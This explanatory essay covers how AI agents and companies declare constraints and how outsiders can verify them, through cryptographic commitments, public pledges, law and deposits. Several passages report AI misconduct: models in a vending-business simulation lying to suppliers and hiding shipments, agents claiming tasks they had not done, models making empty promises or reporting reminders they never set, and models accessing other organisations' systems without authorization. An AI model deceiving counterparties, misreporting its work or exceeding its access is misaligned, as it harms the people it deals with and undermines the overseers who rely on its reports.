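# How AI agents and their makers declare what they will not do, and how others can check

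## What a declared constraint is and what checking it takes

A declared constraint is a public statement by an identified party that it, or an AI agent it runs, will not do a specified thing. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. The declarer is the party that makes the statement, which can be an AI company, the business that operates an agent, or the agent itself. A relying party is anyone who acts on the belief that the constraint holds. Such statements already appear in product documentation and in answers to procurement questionnaires, usually as a single sentence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical one, "a person approves every external email".

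In an invented example, a company runs a purchasing agent, which is a program, built on a language model, that finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and pays their invoices. The company declares that the agent will never pay a supplier more than 5,000 euros without a named person's approval, and that it will never deceive a supplier. The payment limit matters most to those with a claim on the company's money, such as its bank or insurer, and the promise about deception matters to the suppliers. None of them can inspect the agent's inner workings, and most cannot inspect the company's either.

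### What the statement has to name

Both promises are too loose to check. A usable declaration names the declarer, the agent and its version, the forbidden act, the period, and what happens after a breach. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), a web standard, provides a machine-readable way to write down most of this as permissions, prohibitions and duties. It was designed to state terms of use for content such as films and e-books, but its parts fit the payment limit reasonably well.

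| Part | The payment limit, written out | Nearest ODRL term |
|---|---|---|
| Declarer | The operating company, under its registered name | Assigner |
| Agent and version | The purchasing agent, release 3.2 | Assignee |
| Forbidden act | Making a payment of more than 5,000 euros to a supplier without the named person's prior approval | Action, with conditions on amount and approval |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 | Constraint on the date |
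| After a breach | The company suspends the agent and tells its suppliers within two days | Remedy |

A relying party should require more of a prohibition than ODRL does. In ODRL, a prohibition can be valid without naming who issues it, whom it binds or what remedy follows. Once the party at fault has fulfilled every remedy, the prohibition also returns to the state "not infringed". That works for an unpaid licence fee, but a supplier deciding whether to trade with a company next year would prefer that the company's old breach stayed visible.

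A declaration needs to name the version it covers because "the agent" can refer to different systems. Chan and colleagues use the term agent instance for a model and its supporting software as set up for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools, and they point out that two instances of the same model can behave differently. If the company swaps the model in June, or gives the agent a second payment tool, a promise made about the January version may no longer describe any running system. The declaration also needs to state a period, because Chan and colleagues observe that claims about future behaviour can go out of date the longer an agent operates. Anyone who declares "never" with no end date is vouching for software that nobody has written yet.

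Even a good declaration can't be checked until someone arranges the evidence. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only if its policy, its scope, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule are all fixed before anyone gives a verdict.

### Constraints on companies and on single agents

An AI company might declare that it will not release a model until certain safeguards are in place. This constraint binds people, and no software prevents the board from breaking it. It covers a handful of large decisions over several years. The evidence is in meetings and internal test results, and much depends on how people interpret words like "adequate". But a company has a legal identity, and it has money and a reputation to lose.

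An agent under a constraint may take thousands of actions in a week, most of them through software interfaces where another program can inspect them. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a design for detailed constraints on agents that run on supercomputers. Each agent receives a profile at deployment that lists which files it may read, which network addresses it may contact, how much data it may send, which tools it may call, how long it may run, and whether it may share data with other agents. The design ties the profile to the job number that the machine's scheduler gives the running program, so the constraint applies only to that process.

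Neither kind of constraint can replace the other. An auditor could confirm that a cloud provider has a policy of running only agents that passed certain safety standards, but Chan and colleagues warn that certifying companies may achieve little if many users modify and deploy their own agents. Conversely, a perfect limit on release 3.2 of the purchasing agent does not stop the company from starting a second agent with no limit. And because an agent is not a legal entity, any penalty for its breach must fall on someone else, which is another reason to name the declarer.

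### A limit that a program can check, and one that needs judgement

The payment limit is computable: given the right records, a program can return a yes or no, and everyone who runs the program gets the same answer. For each payment *p*, the test is

breach(*p*) = amount(*p*) > 5,000 euros, and no approval exists that comes from the named person, covers this payee and this amount, and precedes *p*.

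Writing the test down forces choices that the original promise left open. One is whether a spending limit applies to each payment or to the running total. If it applies to each payment, the agent can pay a 6,000-euro invoice in two halves and stay within the limit. Another is what counts as an approval. In a constructed case from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation of an email, but the separate server that issues permissions held no matching grant. The firm's policy required the grant, so the email violated the policy despite the user's confirmation. The precise version of a promise also tends to cover less than the original. When Zhao and colleagues rewrite "a person approves every external email" in checkable form, the new version leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch. A relying party should read the precise version,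 since that is the one the declarer can be held to.

The constraint "will never deceive a supplier" is hard to check automatically. It is easy to write as a machine-readable rule, with a field called "deceptive" that must equal "false", but someone still has to decide whether the agent deceived the supplier to fill in that field.

A September 2026 test shows that the difficulty arises in practice. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with 500 dollars. All three lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier 1.35 dollars per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying 1.00, a discounted price it had asked for but not received. The competitor matched the false price.

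Models also get prices wrong unintentionally, so the testers needed a rule for identifying lies. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The rule is sensible, but a supplier who has only the email can't apply it. Applying it requires the agent's context and reasoning, which only the operator might have.

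Even with full access, a checker cannot always tell whether an agent broke a rule. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. The rule about false statements does not settle whether staying silent in this way deceives a supplier. Reasonable people could disagree, at least about the second case.

An operator can replace part of the promise with a computable rule, such as that the agent will never say a price was paid unless an invoice shows it. That rule would have caught the soda email but missed the hidden shipments. According to Zhao and colleagues, this kind of record check cannot verify rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information.

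### Five jobs, and who does them

Any scheme for relying on a declared constraint involves five jobs. Someone declares the constraint. Someone records what the agent does. A witness confirms what went into the record and when, without saying whether the record is true or the actions were permitted. A judge, which may be a person or a procedure, decides whether the recorded facts break the constraint. If they do, someone imposes the remedy.

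Suppose the purchasing company does all five: it writes the limit, keeps the payment log, certifies that the log is sound, rules that an 8,000-euro payment in March fell under an unwritten exception for urgent orders, and waives the penalty. An honest company and a dishonest one would both show a supplier a clean log and a statement that all is well, so outsiders couldn't use this evidence to tell which kind of company they were dealing with. Bookkeeping has long had the same problem, which is why many firms do not let the person who makes a payment also approve it.

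Recording what agents do needs particular care. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites Shapira and colleagues, who found agents that claimed to have finished a task when the state of the underlying system contradicted the claim. The paper concludes that an audit has to verify the system's state independently of the agent's account. For payments, the bank's statement is the obvious second record.

"Checking" can mean witnessing what happened or judging whether it was allowed, and the two are easily confused. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes whether a record is faithful from whether the recorded action followed a rule. A bank can confirm that 8,000 euros left the account at 14:10 on 3 March without judging whether the payment was allowed. That judgment requires the text of the constraint, the approval records and an authority that both sides accept. For high-value deals, *Risks and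 Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming the arbitrators, the standards of evidence and a cancellation period in advance, though it concedes that such disputes proceed only at human speed.

Assigning checks to an outsider helps only if the outsider carries them out. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, sold privacy certificates to websites and claimed to verify their privacy policies. According to the research that Chan and colleagues review, it often made no checks, and sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. Apparently the certificate appealed most to sites that needed help appearing trustworthy.

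### Hashes, signatures and cryptographic commitments

Three cryptographic tools appear in most of these schemes. One is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, the smallest change gives an unrelated one, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Suppose the file with the payment limit hashes to a string beginning 7c1e (the digits are invented). If someone later edits 5,000 to 50,000, the new file might hash to something beginning b904, and anyone who kept the first string can compare the two and see that the text has changed. The hash alone does not show what changed or who changed it.

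A digital signature ties a text to a key. The company keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for the declaration. Anyone can then check the signature against the text and the public key, and the check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. To link the key to a real company, someone must also authenticate the company's legal identity and attach it to the agent or its actions, a step Chan and colleagues call identity binding.

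A cryptographic commitment lets a party fix a statement now and reveal it later. Imagine that the purchasing company has privately told its agent to seek approval from 4,200 euros upward. It does not want suppliers to know, because they would price their offers just underneath, but it wants to be able to prove later that the figure was in place all along. It picks a long random string *r* and publishes

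*c* = H(4,200 ‖ *r*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two items are joined end to end. At the end of the year it reveals 4,200 and *r*, and anyone can recompute *c*. The company cannot switch to 4,900, because it would need a second pair of inputs with the same hash. The random string is there to keep the secret. Without it, a curious supplier could hash every whole number up to 5,000 and find the match at once.

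A cryptographic commitment differs from a commitment device, an arrangement by which a party prevents or penalizes its own future breach. Publishing *c* fixes what the company said, but the company can still ignore the figure without penalty.

Signatures have the same limit. Suppose the agent pays 8,000 euros on 3 March without approval. The signature on the declaration still verifies on 4 March, because payments are not among the three inputs to verification. The signature proves who made the declaration and what it said, but not whether anyone is keeping to it, when the company signed it, or whether the company has signed a laxer version for somebody else.

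*From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) sketches a protocol in which each agent publishes a signed, machine-readable policy. The policy's hash goes onto a shared ledger, and every later entry in the agent's log includes that hash, so a reader can tell which policy was supposed to govern which action. The paper presents this as a blueprint and treats the declaration as the baseline for evaluating later behaviour, which seems right. It also claims that a declaration encodes what the agent intended, but that goes too far, since a signed file shows only what someone published under the agent's key.

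### Six methods and two questions

Six methods give a relying party some assurance beyond the signed text. Published pledges expose a declarer who breaks them to reputational harm and sometimes legal liability. Commitment devices set a penalty for a breach in advance, such as the loss of a stake, which is money or another asset that the declarer forfeits if someone establishes a breach. Tamper-evident records let others detect later changes to a declaration or to a log of actions. Hardware attestation provides a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine is running. Verifiable credentials are digitally signed claims, for example about an agent's limits, that others can check without contacting the issuer. Gates check each requested action before it can run. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a gate that requires the agent to first supply a machine-checkable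 proof that the action preserves the agreed constraints.

The methods differ on two questions. The first is whether anyone can show that an agent did not do something, since a log that omits a payment still looks complete. A gate tries to avoid this question by blocking the payment. The second is who decides whether the declarer broke the constraint. Until that is settled, no one can rightly collect a stake.

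## Published pledges backed by reputation and law

The simplest way to declare a constraint is to publish it. The purchasing company could put both its promises on its website without a deposit, an auditor or new software.

There is a good case for relying on published pledges alone. A pledge takes little effort to make, so a small firm can make one as easily as a large one. It can also cover conduct that no machine can check. If a firm pledges never to deceive a supplier, a supplier who catches its agent quoting a false price can cite the pledge without first agreeing on a computable definition of deceit. The firm can revise a pledge when it learns that a safeguard does not work. Pledges also give critics and staff a standard to cite, so an engineer who objects to a launch can point to the company's own text instead of her own opinion. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies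 Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and use one approach across countries with different laws.

But a pledge is just as cheap for a company that means to break it. A declarer who cares only about money keeps a pledge as long as

*G* < *q* × *L*,

where *G* is the gain from breaking it, *q* is the probability that others find out and agree that it was a breach, and *L* is the loss that follows. Plenty of people keep promises at a loss. But a relying party usually can't see the declarer's motives, so it has to estimate these three quantities.

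### The record of the 2023 White House commitments

The best evidence on compliance concerns eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on safety. The White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance.

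Wang and colleagues turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company and indicator, two of them independently searched the material that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a point if it documented compliance. Leaks and press reports did not count. The mean score was 53.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent.

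Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper reports that eleven of the sixteen scored zero and none got full marks. It gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results, but only the lower figure is possible if those counts are right.

A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it could score zero on that commitment, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish evidence. The mean of 53 percent therefore does not imply that the companies broke half their promises. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many because they make no audio or image models. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organizations, although encryption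 on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study gives better evidence about *q*. The two scorers disagreed on nearly a quarter of the 480 judgements, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core reason. For example, one company committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", which could mean many different things. If two researchers with the same documents disagree that often, a customer or a newspaper will struggle to establish that a company broke its word.

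The scores also don't measure what the pledges changed. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, published after the 2024 election, noted that the companies might have done the same work without a pledge. FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments under the next president, and only some said they would.

### A pledge that Anthropic dropped and one that it kept

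Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised that the company would pause the development of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. This was more specific than any promise the White House obtained. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. Under the new text, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's goals for safeguards, and on published Risk Reports.

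Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The company also said it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made a pledge tied to such thresholds hard to apply.

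Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had read a draft. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A blunter objection is that if a promise to pause lapses when rivals press ahead, it lapses when outsiders would most want it kept. Anthropic's argument about the weakest developers may well be right, but the company could have made the same argument when it made the promise in 2023, because AI companies were already competing hard then.

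Anthropic changed the text of its pledge in public and gave reasons, which strictly speaking did not break the pledge. The freedom to make such changes is one of the advantages of a plain pledge, but for anyone who had counted on a pause, the result was much the same as a broken pledge. Anyone relying on a pledge that the declarer can revise at will should treat it as a statement of current policy, and should look for a notice period or an end date before relying on it for longer.

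Two days later Anthropic refused to give up a different pledge. It had a contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and its models ran on the department's classified networks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the company maintained two "red lines" that barred the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded "all lawful use" without those restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" comply (Kanchwala, 2026, *'We Cannot In Good Conscience Accede To Their Request'*).

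The response went well beyond cancelling a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every federal agency to give up Anthropic's products for good, declared that the company posed a supply chain risk to national security, and barred defence contractors from dealing with it at all, even on work that had nothing to do with the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, which would leave most customers unaffected.

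How much this cost Anthropic is disputed. The Pentagon contract was worth up to 200 million dollars, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Anthropic warned of billions in lost business and damage to its reputation, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. In April, judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to a ruling quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) noted that OpenAI, a rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic.

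The dispute was still unresolved in late November 2026. The government had made two designations under different statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it publicly. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. Contractors therefore still had to treat that designation as binding, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the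 court would probably grant the rehearing.

The appeals court's reasoning matters for anyone who makes this kind of pledge. Anthropic had written its restrictions into a contract and had also trained Claude to decline certain tasks, which makes a restriction more dependable than a contract clause alone. The majority held that this training amounted to "manipulating" the product under the statute, whatever the motive. Because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the department could reasonably fear that a critical system might fail to engage, according to the opinion quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against a US company that openly builds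 in safety restrictions. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that seventeen former officials told the court that no company could keep a safety commitment if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a supply chain risk designation.

So within one week the same company gave up one pledge and accepted a large loss to keep another. Differences between the pledges may explain this. The use restrictions were in a contract with a named customer, who was publicly asking Anthropic to abandon them, so giving way would have been visible at once. The promise to pause was not made to any particular party, and keeping it would have meant falling behind for an unknown length of time. This is a guess about motives from two cases. The dispute is still strong evidence that Anthropic will bear a large loss to keep its use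 restrictions, which suppliers and customers can't learn from the text of a pledge. It doesn't show that nobody ever used Claude for a forbidden purpose, and the appeals court cited a disagreement over whether the restrictions covered one overseas military operation.

### The White House Accord and its dates

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team is to check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess them as well. An independent committee of the board is to receive the reports and make sure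 problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. According to the National Law Review, it includes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, sets no standards for auditors' qualifications or methods, and does not require the companies to publish the audit reports. Wang and colleagues had criticized the 2023 commitments for lacking any way to monitor them or inform the public, and the accord as signed has much of the same problem.

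Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December 2026 and agreed on some deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| What the companies agreed to | Date | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Whether the announcement appears |
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether a company names its auditor, if it chooses to |
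| Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| "Aim to have" a board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether the company reports a meeting |
| Ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways | None | Only incidents that someone discloses |

Only the announcement both has a date and can be checked without further help from the company. If a company has announced nothing by 1 January, anyone can establish the breach. The auditor promise comes close, since a company that has hired an auditor would have little reason to hide the name. The date for the board meeting is only an aim, so a company whose committee first meets in March could still claim to have kept its word.

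Four of the five items are promises to set something up. Only the ban on hacking resembles a declared constraint, and it has no deadline, measure or agreed consequence. It is also the item that most needs them. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic had already reported four cases of its models accessing other organizations' systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

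### When breaking a pledge breaks the law

A legislature can turn a voluntary pledge into a legal duty without writing the pledge itself. California did this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to one million dollars per violation.

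For a company of that size, one such penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the fine itself adds little to *L*. An official finding that the company had ignored its own safety rules would probably hurt it more. The law also raises *q* somewhat, because it gives a public official a reason to investigate.

California's SB 53 penalizes a developer that departs from its framework, so a developer that promises less runs less risk. The law allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company can also keep its bolder promises in a separate document. Anthropic, for example, has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so a departure from the policy does not automatically violate the framework.

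A law can oblige a company to follow its own framework, but somebody still has to decide what the framework requires when its wording is unclear. In an early allegation under SB 53, in February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model with high cyber capability could also work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

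Companies outside SB 53, such as the one with the purchasing agent, are subject to the general law on deception. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive for more than two decades. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, the seller of privacy certificates, had skipped its promised annual review more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The law also limits how companies can revise their promises. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, the seller of the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, with renting out customers' data against its privacy policy, then rewriting the policy and applying the new version to data it had collected under the old one.

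Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader misleads consumers if it claims to be bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it, provided that the breach could sway a consumer's decision. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not merely aspirational, a distinction that is also useful outside consumer protection. The payment limit would meet that standard, but a promise to "aim to" hold a board meeting probably would not. Because the directive protects consumers, a supplier, as a business, would need to rely on contract law or national rules on unfair competition.

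Whether a stranger can enforce a promise that a company made to the whole world is a harder question of contract law. Legal scholars have studied it most closely for patents. In 2014 Tesla announced that it would not start patent lawsuits against anyone who used its technology in good faith. Another carmaker might rely on that pledge when designing a battery and then face a lawsuit from Tesla, or from a firm that had bought the patents. To defend itself under a contract, the carmaker would normally have to show that it accepted an offer and gave something in return. It could instead invoke promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which courts enforce some promises because another party reasonably relied on them. But it would then have to prove that it knew of this particular pledge and acted on it, which is hard for a firm that was following an industry trend.

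Jorge Contreras proposed a way round this in *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (2015). He borrowed from US securities law, where investors who sue over a false public statement don't always have to prove that they read it, because courts presume that the market price reflected it. He argued that courts should likewise presume that a market relied on a public patent pledge, and let the patent holder try to rebut the presumption. The idea suits AI pledges well, since companies also address them to everyone at once. But it remains a proposal, and a supplier would be unwise to depend on it. A supplier with any bargaining power can more simply have the payment limit and the promise about deception copied into the supply contract. Breaking them is then an ordinary breach of contract, and the supplier doesn't have to prove that it read the company's website.

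### Promises that agents make themselves

Agents also make promises while working, and these can be weaker than any company's pledge because the agent may have no means of keeping them. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that will not run again until the user writes. They call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or the software that runs it could carry it out. This depends only on how the operator set up the agent, so a checker can detect an empty promise as soon as the agent makes it.

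The study used 293 requests, either written for the test or collected, that invite a promise, such as asking for a reminder or a summary the next morning. It tested four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 8 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, was tested separately in the same way. In some setups the model had no tools, while others gave it a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. Half the runs included a short paragraph stating what the model could and couldn't do after the conversation. A response failed if it made an empty promise, claimed an action that had not happened, or promised something feasible without calling the tool needed to do it.

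| Setup | Four open-weight models, failures | GPT-6.1 Sol, failures |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, limits not explained | 45.9% | 4.4% |
| No tools, limits explained | 25.0% | 1.7% |
| Scheduler available, limits not explained | 14.8% | about 3% |

In the first setup, 37.2 percent of the open-weight models' responses contained an empty promise, and another 8.7 percent reported an action that never took place, such as "Done! I've set a reminder." Rates ranged from 35.5 percent for Qwen3.5 to 59.7 percent for Ministral 3.

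These rates are probably somewhat too high. The automatic checker sometimes flagged replies that human annotators considered honest, and if every such disagreement is resolved in the models' favour, the 45.9 percent falls to 31.5 percent. More than half the requests came from hand-written templates, which produced far more failures than requests taken from real voice commands. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. But the gap between the small models and the frontier model is too wide for these problems to explain, and many businesses run small models because they are cheap.

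The remedies also had drawbacks. Strict instructions never to promise an action without scheduling it cut failures by 40.6 percentage points where the model had no tools. Where it had a scheduler, they cut failures by only 4.4 points, and refusals of requests that the models could have served rose by 8.8 points. A checker that made the model rewrite flagged replies did better, although rewriting only made the replies honest and did not make the model set the reminder. The checker cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler, and it raised refusals by only 0.8 points in the scheduler setup.

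Unlike these promises to act, a declared constraint is a promise not to do something. An agent with no payment tool cannot break a promise never to overpay. But suppose the purchasing agent can make payments, has no memory between conversations, and writes to a supplier, "I will never again order from you without a signed quote." The next instance will not know about this promise, so it is empty unless the company has stored the rule where later instances must consult it or has built it into the payment system. The supplier should ask the company, rather than the agent, where the rule is stored and what enforces it.

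## Commitment devices that make a breach costly

A declarer can back its declaration with a commitment device. For example, the purchasing company could place a deposit with an escrow agent, a third party that holds assets for others, and agree to lose the deposit if the purchasing agent breaks the payment limit. This fixes the amount lost in advance, whereas the loss from breaking a published pledge depends on how customers, reporters and courts react.

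### Binding oneself against others and against one's later self

Two economists worked out the idea separately in the mid-1950s. In "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956), Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain against an opponent by visibly giving up some of his own choices. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees the fire has to plan for an army that will stay and fight. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". This works only if the enemy knows about it, because burning the bridge in secret would trap the army without changing the enemy's plans.

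In a paper published the same year, Robert Strotz considered people whose preferences change over time. Someone may plan today to save next year's bonus and then want to spend it when it arrives. A person who foresees this can do better by restricting the later choice now, and the restriction can work even if no one else sees it. Odysseus restricted himself in this way when he had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reached the Sirens.

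A declarer can have both problems at once. The purchasing company wants its bank to believe the payment limit, which is Schelling's problem. It may also expect that its own managers will later want to make an exception for an urgent invoice, which is Strotz's. Anthropic's dropped promise to pause development also resembles Strotz's case, and the company had staked nothing that it would lose by changing the text.

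### Raising the cost or removing the option

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They distinguish costly signals, which work through what the declarer gives up or stands to lose, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the forbidden act very difficult or impossible. A deposit is a costly signal, while taking away the purchasing agent's payment tool would be a foreclosure guarantee, as would adding a gate that requires a proof before each payment.

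Whether a cost deters a breach depends on when the declarer incurs it and whether keeping the promise avoids it. Patell and Guest use four categories from international relations research, and these apply fairly well to the purchasing company.

| Kind of cost | When the declarer pays | Example | Makes a breach less attractive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only after a breach | A public pledge, if customers leave when the company breaks it | Yes |
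| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens | An expensive audit before launch | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens | The yearly salary of a compliance officer | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | A deposit | Yes |

On its own, an audit's high price is weak evidence of a company's good faith, because a company that plans to cheat its suppliers will also pay for the audit if it needs their trust to do so. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state would gain even more than a peaceful one from seeming peaceful, so it would willingly incur the same sunk costs. The audit may still find faults in the software.

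Removing the option to breach is harder to verify than a penalty, although it sounds stronger. A rival state would have to know that the AI systems it can see lack the dangerous ability and that no hidden systems exist. A supplier has the same difficulty with a company that might run a second, unrestricted agent. A deposit helps here because the company can word the promise to cover every agent it runs. It then loses the deposit if a hidden agent breaches the promise, just as it would if the declared one did, provided that somebody finds out.

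The parties also have to agree when the declarer gets its deposit back. If the escrow agent returns the money on a fixed date, the declarer can break the promise the next day. The purchasing company's declaration ends on 31 December 2027, so the escrow agent should hold the money until someone has checked December's payments. For promises with no end date, Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the owner can keep using. A country could house its AI chips abroad and run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach.

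### How large the stake has to be

The condition for keeping a plain pledge, *G* < *q* × *L*, carries over to a deposit. The stake *S* takes the place of the loss *L*, and *q* is now the probability that a breach ends in forfeiture. To see why, consider a risk-neutral declarer, meaning one that cares only about its average gain or loss. The declarer gets *G* if nobody establishes the breach and *G* − *S* if somebody does, so on average a breach brings

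(1 − *q*) × *G* + *q* × (*G* − *S*) = *G* − *q* × *S*.

Keeping the promise brings nothing extra. It is therefore the better choice when *G* − *q* × *S* is below zero, which means that

*q* × *S* > *G*, or equivalently *S* > *G* / *q*.

Suppose a supplier offers a discount for paying at once, so an unapproved payment would save the purchasing company 10,000 euros. For a breach to lose money on average, the stake must exceed 12,500 euros if breaches lead to forfeiture 80 percent of the time, or 100,000 euros if they do so 10 percent of the time.

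An honest company gets its deposit back, but it can't use the money in the meantime. If it could otherwise earn 5 percent a year, a deposit of 100,000 euros costs it 5,000 euros a year, and a deposit of 12,500 euros costs it 625. Better detection allows a smaller deposit, so an honest company saves money by paying for it as long as the detection costs less than the smaller deposit saves.

*G* has to include everything the declarer could gain before it loses the stake. A company that could make ten such payments before anyone checked would gain 100,000 euros. If it can lose the stake only once, and the chance of losing it over the whole series is 80 percent, the stake must exceed 125,000 euros.

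The formula also assumes that somebody weighs the gain against the loss. The purchasing agent has no money of its own to lose, and it may overpay because it misread an invoice. The stake can't deter a mistake, but it gives the company a reason to prevent one. With 12,500 euros at stake and an 80 percent chance of detection, each accidental breach costs the company 10,000 euros on average, so the company should be willing to spend up to that amount to prevent one.

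### What happened when people staked their own money

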